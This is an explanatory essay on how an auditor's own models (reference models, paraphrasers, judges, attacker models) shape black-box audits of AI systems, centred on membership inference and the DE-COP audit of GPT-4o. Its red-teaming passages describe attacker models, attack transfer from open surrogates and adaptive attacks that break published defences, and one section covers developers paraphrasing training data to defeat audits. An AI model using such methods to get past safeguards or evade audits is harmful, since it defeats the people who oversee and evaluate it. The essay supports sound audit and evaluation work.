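# How the auditor's own models affect black-box audits of AI systems

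## Why a black-box auditor brings other models

An AI audit is a structured evaluation that checks an AI system against stated requirements or looks for risks, such as leaking private data, reproducing long stretches of copyrighted text, or helping with dangerous requests. In a black-box audit, the auditor can only send inputs to the system and read its outputs. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observed in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that companies often give outside evaluators only this level of access. Time can also be short. For example, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

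An auditor can rarely answer a question about the target model, the one under audit, from its inputs and outputs alone. To find out whether the target has memorized a book, the auditor needs some idea of how it would treat the book if it had never seen it. To find out whether the target helps with dangerous requests, someone has to write many requests and grade many answers. Auditors use other AI models to help with these tasks, so the result of the audit depends partly on those models as well as on the target.

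### What the auditor can see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. Black-box access covers the model's inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds limited information about its inner workings. White-box access covers everything inside the model, including its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its internal activity, and lets the auditor train the model further. Outside-the-box access covers material around the model, such as training data, source code and documentation.

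Between text and weights lies one quantity that matters a great deal for audits of language models. These models write in tokens, pieces of text that Google Cloud's documentation puts at about four characters each. A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, and tokenizers differ: the single letter "x" makes one token or two depending on the model, as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, noted. At each step the model computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities,

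$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

from which it draws the next token. The value $p_i$ is the token probability. Programming interfaces (APIs) that reveal it usually return its logarithm, the log probability.

Many interfaces return no log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of reachable endpoints returned them, and then only for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. Google introduced them for its Gemini models on the Vertex AI platform in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*). OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* lists the parameters that request them as unsupported for its current models, and Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists the same parameters as ignored. Even an interface that returns log probabilities may not return the ones an audit needs. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*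 (2026) had to use a weaker test because some closed APIs give log probabilities for tokens the model generates but not for a text the auditor supplies.

Researchers disagree about what to call this partial view. Casper and colleagues classify access to token probabilities as grey-box. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) classify it as black-box in *The Attacker Moves Second* and treat text-only access as a separate, stricter setting. The broader definition of black-box suits audits better, since an auditor will use whatever the interface returns.

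### What each auditor's model supplies

The need for a baseline is clearest in tests for memorization. A model has memorized a text when it retains that specific text from training, beyond general knowledge of the language or subject. Auditors test for this by extraction, which means getting the model to output the text, or by membership inference, which means deciding from the model's behaviour whether the text was in its training data. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) proved that a low risk of one does not guarantee a low risk of the other. A model may readily output a passage that was predictable anyway, so that training on it had little detectable effect. It may also almost never output a passage even though its behaviour clearly indicates that it was trained on it.

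Many membership tests start from perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. For a text of $N$ tokens it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right),$$

where each $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Training on a text lowers its perplexity. Unfortunately so does plain, predictable prose, and Wu and Cao (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models*, warn that a good model predicts even unseen text well enough to cause false positives.

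A reference model corrects for text that is easy to predict in general. The auditor scores the same text on a second model that presumably was not trained on it, and checks whether the target gives the text a higher probability. One standard score is the ratio of the two probabilities, $P(\text{text} \mid \text{target}) / P(\text{text} \mid \text{reference})$. In the strongest versions, the auditor trains the reference models, some with the text and some without it. Few audits do this because, according to *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026), it usually requires dozens of models trained under conditions that match the target's. The paper calls that retraining the main obstacle to routine use.

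When an auditor can't see the target's probabilities, it can approximate them with a surrogate model. *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (2026) cites work that uses an open-source model for this. The alternative is to ask the target the same thing many times. In *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, Niu, Ge and Huang (2026) estimate each word's probability from such samples.

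Other models write the auditor's test inputs. An attacker model writes prompts meant to make the target misbehave. A paraphraser rewords a text while keeping its meaning, so the auditor can check, for example, whether a credit-scoring model gives the same verdict on a reworded application. Auditors also use paraphrases in memorization quizzes, which ask the target to pick the original passage from among rewrites. An audit of GPT-4o used this design with books from O'Reilly Media.

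The auditor also needs a model to interpret the target's answers. Suppose the target answers a medical question first with "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and then with "We suggest targeted radiation therapy". A word-by-word comparison would treat these as different answers, though they mean the same thing. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) uses this pair to explain why its audit compares meanings. The audit changes one word of a prompt, samples many answers before and after the change, and passes them through an encoder, a model that turns each answer into a list of numbers so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. Safety audits more often use a judge model, which grades each answer as harmful or harmless.

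Finally, a surrogate can stand in for the whole target. The auditor develops an attack on a model that is open to inspection, then sends the finished attack to the closed one. An attack that still works there is said to transfer. Transfer should be easiest within a model family, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen, whose models come from one developer and share architecture, tokenizer and much of their training. Developers of closed models seldom publish a model from the same family.

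### How auditors score the results

A membership test gives every text a score, and the auditor needs to know how well the scores separate members, the texts that were in the training data, from non-members. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often shortened to AUC) measures this as the chance that a randomly chosen member scores above a randomly chosen non-member. If three members score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three non-members score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the member at 0.9 outscores all three non-members and the other two members outscore two each. The member has the higher score in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

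A test can have a good AUROC and still be useless for accusing anyone. In the same example, an auditor who tolerates no false accusations has to set the cutoff above 0.7, which catches only one of the three members. The true positive rate, the share of members that the test flags, is then 33% at a false positive rate of zero. A cutoff of 0.4 catches all three members but also flags one of the three non-members. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, argued for judging these tests by their true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%, and found that most earlier methods did badly on that measure.

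Real results show the same gap. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) tested a small Qwen model fine-tuned on clinical notes against a reference model of the same size and family, a much closer match than an auditor of a closed model could expect. The AUROC was 0.884, but at a 1% false positive rate the test found only 38% of members. Niu and colleagues, working from text alone on GPT-5-Chat, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Claude-4.5-Haiku, found 42% on average at a 5% false positive rate.

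Safety audits report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains an answer that a judge grades as harmful. This rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts per request. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) took 160 requests on which an earlier study had reported a rate of 0.31 for Llama 2 7B Chat, with one response per request and no attack. They drew 50 responses per request at a setting that makes the output more random, counted a request as successful if the judge graded any response as harmful, and got 0.83. Their judge was not identical to the earlier one, but repetition alone can produce a jump of this size. A request with a 1% chance of succeeding on each try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

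### Three errors from a mismatched model

If the auditor's model is a poor match for the target, it can hide a real signal and make the audit falsely reassuring. Suppose the target trained on a text and has a perplexity of 4 on it, while a reference model that never saw the text has a perplexity of 12. The gap suggests that the text was in the target's training data. Now replace the reference with a model that also trained on the text and has a perplexity of 5. Most of the gap disappears, although nothing about the target has changed. Wu and Cao therefore want the reference model's training data to be largely separate from the target's, but concede that this is hard to ensure.

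An audit can also miss signals because its inputs are poorly chosen. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) audited language models on simulated decisions about court cases, credit, college admissions and medical diagnosis. Standard black-box tests, which change the group mentioned in the input text, sometimes suggested little or no bias, but the models' decisions shifted substantially when the researchers altered the internal representation of gender or race. An auditor's model didn't cause this problem, but a model that writes test inputs can miss the relevant ones, as a fixed list can.

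The opposite error is a false alarm, a signal that the auditor's own models create. If every rewrite in a memorization quiz shares the paraphraser's style, the target may pick out the original because its style is different, even if the target has never seen it. Judges raise false alarms more directly, by marking harmless answers as harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four safety judges with human labels for 6,642 answers to attack prompts and found that the judges did, on average, only slightly better than chance. The sample makes the judges look worse than they would across all answers, because it contains only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which leaves out most of the easy refusals. But flagged answers are the ones that an attack success rate counts. Attacks that generate many answers and keep the one a judge rates most harmful gained the most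 from these mistakes, since every extra answer is another chance for a false positive.

A mismatch can also change the ranking of targets. Let $\alpha$ be the true share of attacks that succeed, TPR the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and FPR the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. For single attempts the expected measured rate is

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

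Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two equally vulnerable systems, each with a true rate of harmful answers of $\alpha = 0.5$, and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The measured rates are 0.46 for system A and 0.60 for system B. It follows that the judge catches 76% of A's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones. For B, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%. If A's true rate rose to 0.6, A would be more vulnerable than B, but its measured rate would be 0.52 and it would still look safer.

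Using the same judge for every target does not prevent this, because the judge's error rates depend on which model's answers it is grading. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an evaluation in which two judges, one rule-based and one built on GPT-4, often misclassified Claude 2.1's particular way of answering safely as harmful. The researchers who ran that evaluation rarely saw this error with other models.

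### Why a successful attack proves more than a failed one

If a prompt gets a target to give working instructions for a weapon, the target has that weakness, whether a strong model, a weak model or a person wrote the prompt. Chouldechova and colleagues describe this use of red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its faults, as a kind of "existence proof". The proof requires correct grading, because a judge can mistake a harmless answer for a harmful one and count a failed attack as a success.

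A failed attack shows only that the prompts the auditor tried did not work. The target may be robust, or the attacker model may have been too weak to find a prompt that works, so audit results depend on the attacker's capability. Nasr and colleagues re-tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Using stronger attacks adapted to each defence, they reached success rates above 90% against most of them, and they checked the successes by hand to make sure the attacks were not just exploiting the scoring. An attack success rate with sound grading is therefore best read as a lower bound, because a better attacker could raise it with the same requests and the same number of attempts.

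In extraction, too, a positive finding depends less on the auditor's model than a negative one does. When a target outputs a long passage word for word, the auditor can compare it with the original, and the prompt that produced it hardly matters. Membership inference has no such check, because its evidence is a score relative to a baseline. A poor baseline can raise that score as easily as lower it, so a positive finding depends on the auditor's model as much as a negative one does.

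## The paraphraser in an audit of GPT-4o's training data

The audit that tested GPT-4o on books from O'Reilly Media used a paraphraser to supply the baseline. It followed a method that Duarte, Zhao and colleagues designed for models that return only text and described in *DE-COP* (2024). The method is based on the idea that a model trained on a passage can often pick out the exact wording from a set of rewordings.

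### How DE-COP works

The auditor takes a passage of about 128 tokens (the length used in the main tests) from a book and has a paraphraser reword it three times. Duarte and colleagues used Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023, as the paraphraser. The auditor then tells the target the book's title and author and asks it to pick the verbatim passage from four options, the original and the three paraphrases.

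Language models tend to pick some answer positions more often than others, whatever the options contain. To cancel this bias, the auditor asks the question in all 24 possible orders of the four options. The original appears in each position six times, so a model that always answers "A" gets 25% right, the same as guessing. The target's guess rate for a passage is the share of the 24 orders in which it picks the original. A book with 30 passages yields 720 answers, and the share that are correct is the book's score.

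A target may also pick out the original by its style alone, so DE-COP compares groups of books. Duarte and colleagues put well-known books from 2021 or earlier in a suspect group and books from 2023 onwards, too recent for the models they tested, in a clean group. They left out 2022 because some models might have trained on text from that year. If the suspect books score consistently higher, the auditor infers that the target trained on them. The AUROC, calculated over whole books rather than single passages, averaged 0.92 across five models that returned token probabilities. However, Duarte and colleagues could not know which suspect books the models had trained on, and the two groups differ in publication date as well as in membership in the training data.

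DE-COP needs many passages from the same book. In *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (2025), Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues tested it on 600 single passages, with Claude 2 as the paraphraser and GPT-3.5 as the target. They also did not include the book's title in the question. Of the passages flagged as memorized, 58% were, compared with 51.5% if every passage had been flagged. This is a harsh test of a method built for whole books, but it gives little reason to trust DE-COP's result for a single passage.

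### When the paraphraser's style cancels out

Duarte and colleagues print one of their questions in full, and a target could answer it without having been trained on the book, because the original passage stands out from its three paraphrases. In the original, from *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, Harry asks about a train at "eleven o'clock" and has "ten minutes" left to catch it. All three paraphrases use the digits "11" and "10" and are shorter than the original.

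DE-COP assumes that clues like these help as much with new books as with old ones, so that they cancel when the auditor compares the two groups. Let $s$ be the score the target would get on a book it had never seen, and $m$ the amount that training on the book adds. For the new books $m$ is zero, so the difference between the average scores $g$ of the two groups is

$$\bar g_{\text{old}} - \bar g_{\text{new}} = (\bar s_{\text{old}} - \bar s_{\text{new}}) + \bar m_{\text{old}}.$$

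The auditor wants to measure the last term. The comparison isolates it only if the bracketed expression is zero, which means the paraphraser's style must be equally easy to detect in old and new books.

Suppose a target would score 0.60 on any unread book, and training on a book adds 0.10. The old books then score 0.70 and the new ones 0.60. A paraphraser with a more obvious style might raise these to 0.80 and 0.70 without changing the difference or the AUROC. But if its style stood out only in the old books, they could score 0.70 even if the target had never trained on them, and the audit would wrongly suggest that it had. If its style stood out only in the new books, both groups would score 0.70 and the result would not show the effect of training.

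Older books could score higher than newer ones even if the target never trained on them, because their paraphrases may be easier to detect. Older prose may differ more from a modern paraphraser's style. The paraphraser also has its own training cutoff, and it may reword a book it trained on differently from one that is new to it. In technical books, a target trained on other sources about an older programming tool may detect when a paraphrase gets a detail wrong, but it would not have that advantage with a tool released after the target's cutoff.

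### Claude on its own family's paraphrases

Duarte and colleagues suspected that Claude might have an advantage on its own paraphrases, so they tested Claude 2.1 on two sets. Its AUROC was 0.948 on paraphrases by Claude 2.0 and 0.884 on paraphrases by ChatGPT. They took this as a sign that a model may be slightly better at identifying text it generated.

Self-recognition alone doesn't fully explain the gap. If Claude recognises Claude's paraphrases, it can rule them out for every book, and a boost that is the same for old and new books doesn't change the AUROC. To raise the AUROC, recognition would have to help more with the suspect books. Claude 2.0's paraphrases may also have made a better test than ChatGPT's for any target. Running ChatGPT as a second target on both sets would have helped separate the two explanations. ChatGPT should do better on its own paraphrases if self-recognition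 matters most, and better on Claude's if those make the better test. Duarte and colleagues ran the swap only on Claude and reported only the AUROC, without separate guess rates for the two groups. Their result shows that the paraphraser can matter but doesn't establish the reason.

Duarte and colleagues did check whether the paraphrases of the suspect books gave the answer away to people. Ten human readers took the same quiz on passages from 25 books in each group. They got 34% right, a little better than guessing, and did better on the recent books. The models had done better on the older ones, so Duarte and colleagues concluded that training explained the models' scores. The check does make it unlikely that the old books had obvious giveaways, but some of the readers were not native speakers of English, and Duarte and colleagues acknowledge that the formal prose of older books may have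 been harder for them. More importantly, a model that has processed billions of sentences may detect clues that are too subtle for ten human readers.

Some of the paraphrases in the DE-COP dataset were also defective. *Copyright Detection in Large Language Models* (Szczecina, Gaffori and Li, 2025) reports empty entries, error messages and half-finished sentences among them. Some were only 20% as long as the original and others 250% as long. If one of the four options is an error message, a target that guesses among the other three is right 33% of the time instead of 25%. These defects cancel out if they are equally common in both groups, but the paper gives no breakdown by group. It recommends filtering out invalid paraphrases and evening out the lengths before running the quiz, which takes little work and needs no access to the target.

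### The O'Reilly audit

Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss applied DE-COP to OpenAI's models in *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (2025). They used 34 copyrighted books from O'Reilly Media, which publishes mainly on technology. Some of the text is free to read online and the rest is behind a paywall. They took 13,962 paragraphs from the books and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the paraphrases. The targets were all OpenAI models, so none was tested on paraphrases written by a model from its own family.

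On the paywalled text, GPT-4o had an AUROC of 0.82, with an interval from 0.60 to 0.96. The smaller GPT-4o Mini scored 0.56 and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.54, both close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Rosenblat and colleagues concluded that GPT-4o strongly recognised the paywalled books and that GPT-4o Mini had no knowledge of them.

GPT-4o Mini is a useful comparison because it has the same training cutoff as GPT-4o. If the old books scored higher only because language had changed, or because Claude's style was easier to spot in them, GPT-4o Mini should show some of the same difference. With Claude's paraphrases it showed almost none, which is evidence that the bracket in the equation above is small. This evidence is weaker because GPT-4o is much better at spotting paraphrases, so it could pick up a difference in style that GPT-4o Mini misses.

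### What happened when the paraphraser changed

Rosenblat and colleagues also repeated the audit on 1,280 paragraphs, about 9% of the total, using Claude, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen in turn as the paraphraser. The AUROCs were as follows:

| Paraphraser | GPT-4o | GPT-4o Mini | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Gemma | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Qwen | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.55 |

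These figures combine free and paywalled text, so the comparable figure for GPT-4o is its AUROC of 0.79 on all the text in the full audit, not the 0.82 for paywalled text. With Claude as the paraphraser in both cases, moving to the smaller sample lowered the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.74.

With every paraphraser, GPT-4o had the highest AUROC of the three targets and GPT-3.5 Turbo the lowest. This supports the claim that GPT-4o recognised the books better than the other two did. But the scores varied with the paraphraser, by 0.11 for GPT-4o, 0.12 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.17 for GPT-4o Mini.

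For GPT-4o Mini, the choice of paraphraser could change the conclusion. An auditor who used only Claude would get 0.51 and report no sign of memorization, while one who used only Qwen would get 0.68 and might report a moderate sign. The Qwen result would also weaken the case against GPT-4o. If GPT-4o Mini hadn't trained on the books, something other than memorization would be raising the old books' scores, and it could be raising them for GPT-4o too. If GPT-4o Mini had trained on them, it could no longer serve as a control.

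The swap results have no intervals, so it is hard to tell how much of this movement is due to chance. The interval for GPT-4o's main result was 0.36 wide, and the swaps used a sample a tenth of the size, so their results are unlikely to be more precise. But errors from the choice of books affect all three paraphrasers alike, so the differences between paraphrasers should be less noisy than the AUROCs. The AUROC was lowest with Claude as the paraphraser for all three targets. An interval for each difference would show whether that pattern is real. If it is, Rosenblat and colleagues happened to choose the paraphraser least likely to produce an accusation, and their main result for GPT-4o is conservative.

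The interval of 0.60 to 0.96 around the main result does not cover this source of error either, because it describes the uncertainty with Claude as the paraphraser. The small swap test is the only evidence of how the result might have differed with another model.

The number of queries is one obstacle to a larger test. Each question contains four passages, and the auditor asks it 24 times, once for each order of the passages. Ravichander and colleagues therefore estimate that testing a passage of $N$ tokens takes about $96N$ input tokens, excluding paraphrasing. Testing 13,962 paragraphs takes about 335,000 questions per target, and each additional paraphraser requires the same number again.

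### Stronger targets leave less to measure

On books that the targets could not have trained on, and so could not have memorized, GPT-3.5 Turbo picked the original 31% of the time, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-4o Mini picked it 57% of the time and GPT-4o 78%. Most of GPT-4o's success in the quiz therefore comes from telling a human author's text from Claude's rewording of it.

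A high rate on unseen books does not bias the comparison by itself, since the AUROC depends only on which books score higher than which. But it leaves less room for training to raise the rate. GPT-3.5 Turbo could gain up to 69 percentage points from training on a book, and GPT-4o only 22. Rosenblat and colleagues mention 96% as a level at which the method would reach a ceiling. If training on a book halved a target's errors, a target that starts at 78% would rise to 89%, which is easy to detect over hundreds of paragraphs. One that starts at 96% would rise only to 98%, and ordinary variation between books could hide that difference.

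At least one model was already close to that level in a later test. For *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2026), Janicki, Kanoulas and colleagues ran DE-COP on excerpts from research papers and Wikipedia articles. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was one of their targets, so they used the older Claude 3 Haiku as the paraphraser to reduce the risk that Sonnet would recognise its own writing. Sonnet still picked the original for 82% of the research papers that were too recent for its training data and 92% of the older ones, and for 86% of both recent and older Wikipedia text. GPT-4o picked the original for 69% of the recent papers and 75% of the older ones, and for about 75% of both recent and older Wikipedia text. The AUROCs they report for their targets were all close to 0.5.

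These results don't refute the O'Reilly audit. Janicki and colleagues classified each short excerpt separately, without the benefit of pooling hundreds of paragraphs from one book. They assumed, but couldn't check, that the older texts were in the training data. Their old and new Wikipedia excerpts were versions of the same articles, so a target model might already have been trained on much of the "new" text. But the high rates on recent text fit the pattern in the O'Reilly audit, where the stronger models also did better on unseen books. Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4o, so an auditor using DE-COP on a current one would need paraphrases that are much harder to tell from human writing.

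The rates also depend on the paraphraser and the material. GPT-4o Mini picked the original 57% of the time on unseen O'Reilly books, but in Janicki and colleagues' test it did so only 41% of the time on the recent research papers and 32% on the recent Wikipedia text. Both the texts and the paraphrasers differed, so it is impossible to tell which caused the difference. Either way, an auditor cannot use a target's rate on unseen text from one audit as the baseline in another.

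### Five unseen books

The O'Reilly comparison included only five books that GPT-4o could not have trained on. The AUROC is calculated over pairs of one older book and one of these five, so each of the five appears in a fifth of the pairs. If one were unusually easy or hard for reasons unrelated to training, it could move the AUROC by as much as 0.2. This explains much of the interval's width.

Five books are also too few to set a threshold for accusing anyone. The lowest nonzero false positive rate an auditor can observe with five books is 20%, so a threshold that wrongly flagged none of them might still wrongly flag one in ten unseen books.

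O'Reilly Media had released parts of two of the five newer books early, so some of their text may have reached GPT-4o's training data. If so, their scores would be too high for unseen books, which would narrow the gap between old and new books and make the audit understate how well GPT-4o recognised the older ones. This error would favour OpenAI, but dropping both books to correct it would leave only three for comparison.

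The auditors also had a stake in the result, which they declared. Tim O'Reilly, one of the three authors, founded the company that publishes the books. He wrote on O'Reilly Media's website that reports of Meta training its Llama models on LibGen, a Russian database of pirated books, had made him wonder whether OpenAI had done the same. The study came out of the AI Disclosures Project at the Social Science Research Council (2025), which claimed in a headline that the research "reveals" that OpenAI's models were trained on non-public copyrighted content. An interval from 0.60 to 0.96 does not support so firm a claim. The auditors' stake makes an independent repetition more valuable, with someone else choosing the paraphraser and the unseen books. But it is no reason to think the numbers are wrong, and the swap test is a check that many disinterested auditors omit.

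Even a conclusive result would not show how the text got into the training data. DE-COP tests whether a model recognises the wording of a book. A model could have learned that wording from O'Reilly Media's own site, from a pirated copy, or from long quotations elsewhere.

### If the developer paraphrases too

An auditor might use this kind of evidence in a copyright dispute, where the developer has a reason to hide what it trained on. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026), Ertan, Böge and colleagues describe such a dispute as a procedure with three parties. A prosecutor claims that a text was in a model's training data and offers a membership score as evidence. The accused developer may have reworded its training data beforehand. A judge, who cannot see the training data, decides by checking whether the score exceeds a fixed threshold. Ertan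 and colleagues argue that a test is reliable enough for this purpose only if its score hardly changes when someone rewords a text without changing its meaning.

To find out whether existing tests meet that standard, Ertan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small Meta model, on texts from five sources. They trained some copies on the original texts and others on paraphrases. DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast wrote the paraphrases in separate runs. The procedure generated several versions of each text and favoured those that kept the meaning while sharing few words with the original. The researchers then ran nine membership tests with the original texts as queries, and averaged the results across the three paraphrasers so that the outcome would not depend on one paraphraser's quirks.

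The strongest of the nine tests compares the target's probabilities with those of a reference model. On Wikipedia text, its AUROC fell from 0.90 for models trained on the originals to 0.75 for those trained on paraphrases, and to 0.57 when the procedure also removed names, numbers and dates. At a 1% false positive rate, the share of training texts it identified fell from 16% to 7% and then to 2%. Those figures are for models fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. After full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, the tests still reached AUROCs of 0.7 to 0.8 despite the paraphrasing. The developer would lose little by paraphrasing, since judge models rated the LoRA models' answers to questions about the material at 52.8 on average after training on paraphrases and 49.5 after training on the originals.

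DE-COP was not among the nine tests, but it probably has the same weakness. It tests whether the target can recognise a book's exact wording, which is missing from the training data if the target trained only on a reworded version. One of the auditor's paraphrases might even be closer than the original to the text the target trained on.

This weakness casts more doubt on low scores than on high ones. Rewording a book before training makes it harder to detect, so a low score like GPT-4o Mini's could mean that the model never trained on the book or that it trained on a reworded version. Rewording does not explain a high score like GPT-4o's. The threats to that result come from the audit itself, mainly the choice of paraphraser and the small number of unseen books. Ertan and colleagues conclude more broadly that membership tests are insufficient on their own as evidence in copyright cases. Their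 experiments support this conclusion for negative results. For positive results, the stronger argument is that a threshold that keeps false accusations rare on one kind of text may not do so on another, a point they take from earlier work.

The court in at least one major case did not need to answer this question. Ertan and colleagues note that the 2025 ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, on the use of books for training, relied entirely on documents and the company's own admissions. For cases where the developer admits nothing, they suggest that auditors could test many paraphrases of a suspect text and combine the scores to look for a signal that survives rewording. The auditor would still need a paraphraser, and would have to show that the result did not depend on the choice of paraphraser.

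## The reference model in membership inference

DE-COP uses paraphrases as its baseline because it works on targets that return only text. When a target also returns the probability of a text that the auditor supplies, the auditor can use a reference model instead and compare the two models' probabilities. Taking logarithms turns the ratio of the probabilities into a subtraction:

$$s(x) = \log p_{\text{target}}(x) - \log p_{\text{ref}}(x).$$

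A high score suggests that the target trained on the text $x$. Auditors usually divide the score by the number of tokens, so that long texts don't get extreme scores just for being long. If both models use the same tokenizer, the score per token is the logarithm of the ratio of the reference's perplexity to the target's.

### What the subtraction removes

Subtracting the target's log-perplexity from the reference model's should remove the effect of how easy a text is to predict. Suppose the target has a perplexity of 20 on a passage from a chemistry paper that it was trained on, and 10 on a news report that it wasn't. By perplexity alone, the news report looks more like training data. A reference model trained on neither text has a perplexity of 30 on the chemistry passage and 10 on the news report. The scores are $\log(30/20) = 0.41$ and $\log(10/10) = 0$, so the chemistry passage correctly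 ranks higher.

To see when this works, take a model's loss on a text, which is the logarithm of its perplexity, and split it into three parts:

$$L_M(x) = d(x) + w_M(x) - t_M(x).$$

Here $d(x)$ is the difficulty of the text for any model, $w_M(x)$ is how much worse model $M$ does on texts of this kind, and $t_M(x)$ is how much training on this particular text lowered its loss. The score per token is the reference's loss minus the target's:

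$$s(x) = t_{\text{target}}(x) - t_{\text{ref}}(x) + \big[w_{\text{ref}}(x) - w_{\text{target}}(x)\big].$$

The difficulty cancels out. The auditor wants to measure $t_{\text{target}}$, so $t_{\text{ref}}$ should be zero. The bracketed term can have any value as long as its average is the same for members and non-members. For example, if the reference is weaker than the target by the same margin on every text, every score shifts by the same amount and the ranking doesn't change.

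### A reference that trained on the same texts

If the reference model also trained on $x$, its gain from that training offsets the target's. In the first section's example, the offset cuts the score from $\log(12/4) = 1.10$ to $\log(5/4) = 0.22$.

Overlap is harder to notice when the reference trained on only some of the texts. Suppose a clean reference would separate members from non-members perfectly, for an AUROC of 1. If the reference trained on half of the members, and gained as much from them as the target did, those members score like non-members. They rank above a non-member only half the time, and the AUROC falls to 0.75. Suppose instead that the target memorized nothing, so that a clean reference would give 0.5, but the reference trained on half of the non-members. Its low loss on those texts pushes their scores below all the others, and the AUROC rises to 0.75. An auditor who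 gets 0.75 can't tell from the number alone which case occurred.

Developers of open-weight models seldom publish their full training data, so an auditor can rarely rule out an overlap. An old model with a known training set is a safer reference. *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-2 XL as the reference for every target. OpenAI released it in 2019 and left Wikipedia out of its training data, which makes it a clean reference for Wikipedia text. But an old, small model also differs from a newer target in what it predicts well.

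### A reference that does better on one group

The bracket in the equation causes trouble when the reference's weakness relative to the target differs between the two groups. Suppose a target has memorized nothing. Its perplexity is 20 on a group of old texts, which the auditor suspects it trained on, and 25 on a group of new texts, which it can't have trained on. The result depends on the reference:

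| Reference | Perplexity, old texts | Perplexity, new texts | Score, old | Score, new | Apparent training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally weak on both groups | 40 | 50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | Neither group |
| Stronger on new texts | 40 | 40 | 0.69 | 0.47 | Old texts |
| Weaker on new texts | 40 | 70 | 0.69 | 1.03 | New texts |

A reference could be stronger on new texts simply because its training data ran to a later date. A reference that is weaker on the new texts can also hide real memorization of the old ones. If the target had trained on the old texts and its perplexity on them had fallen to 16, the old texts' score would rise to 0.92, still below the new texts' 1.03.

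The results of He and colleagues on WikiMIA, a benchmark of Wikipedia texts about dated events, look like the last row of the table. The benchmark treats texts about events before a model's release as members and texts about later events as non-members. An AUROC below 0.5 means non-members tended to score higher.

| Target | Perplexity alone | GPT-2 XL as reference | One minus the perplexity result |
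|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

The reference model made the test worse for every target and reversed the ranking for three of the four. GPT-2 XL's weakness on recent events may be one reason, and the form of the score is probably another. He and colleagues subtracted the perplexities rather than their logarithms. In the first row of the earlier table, where the logarithmic scores are equal, the differences in perplexity are 20 for old texts and 25 for new ones, so the new texts look like training data.

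If the reference's perplexity were always the same multiple of the target's, ranking by the plain difference would reverse the ranking by perplexity, and the AUROC would be one minus the perplexity result, as in the last column. The reported figures are close to this for Llama 2 and Falcon but not for OPT and especially not for Pythia, so using the plain difference can't be the whole explanation. Repeating the test with log perplexities would show how much GPT-2 XL itself worsened the results.

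### Members and non-members from different years

The figures for perplexity alone are also a poor standard of comparison, because WikiMIA's members and non-members differ in date. New texts mention new people, products and events, which may make them harder for a model to predict. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) reviews the criticism of such benchmarks. Several earlier studies had used a model's training cutoff to sort texts into members and non-members and reported AUROCs of about 0.8. Critics objected that the newer texts come from a different distribution. When researchers drew both groups from the same distribution, the tests often did barely better than guessing.

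He and colleagues acknowledge the objection but argue that separating training texts from later ones has practical uses. An auditor often has old suspect texts and new clean ones, as in the O'Reilly audit. But a test that responds to a text's date would flag any old text, including one that the developer never used, so it can't support an accusation that the developer used a particular text.

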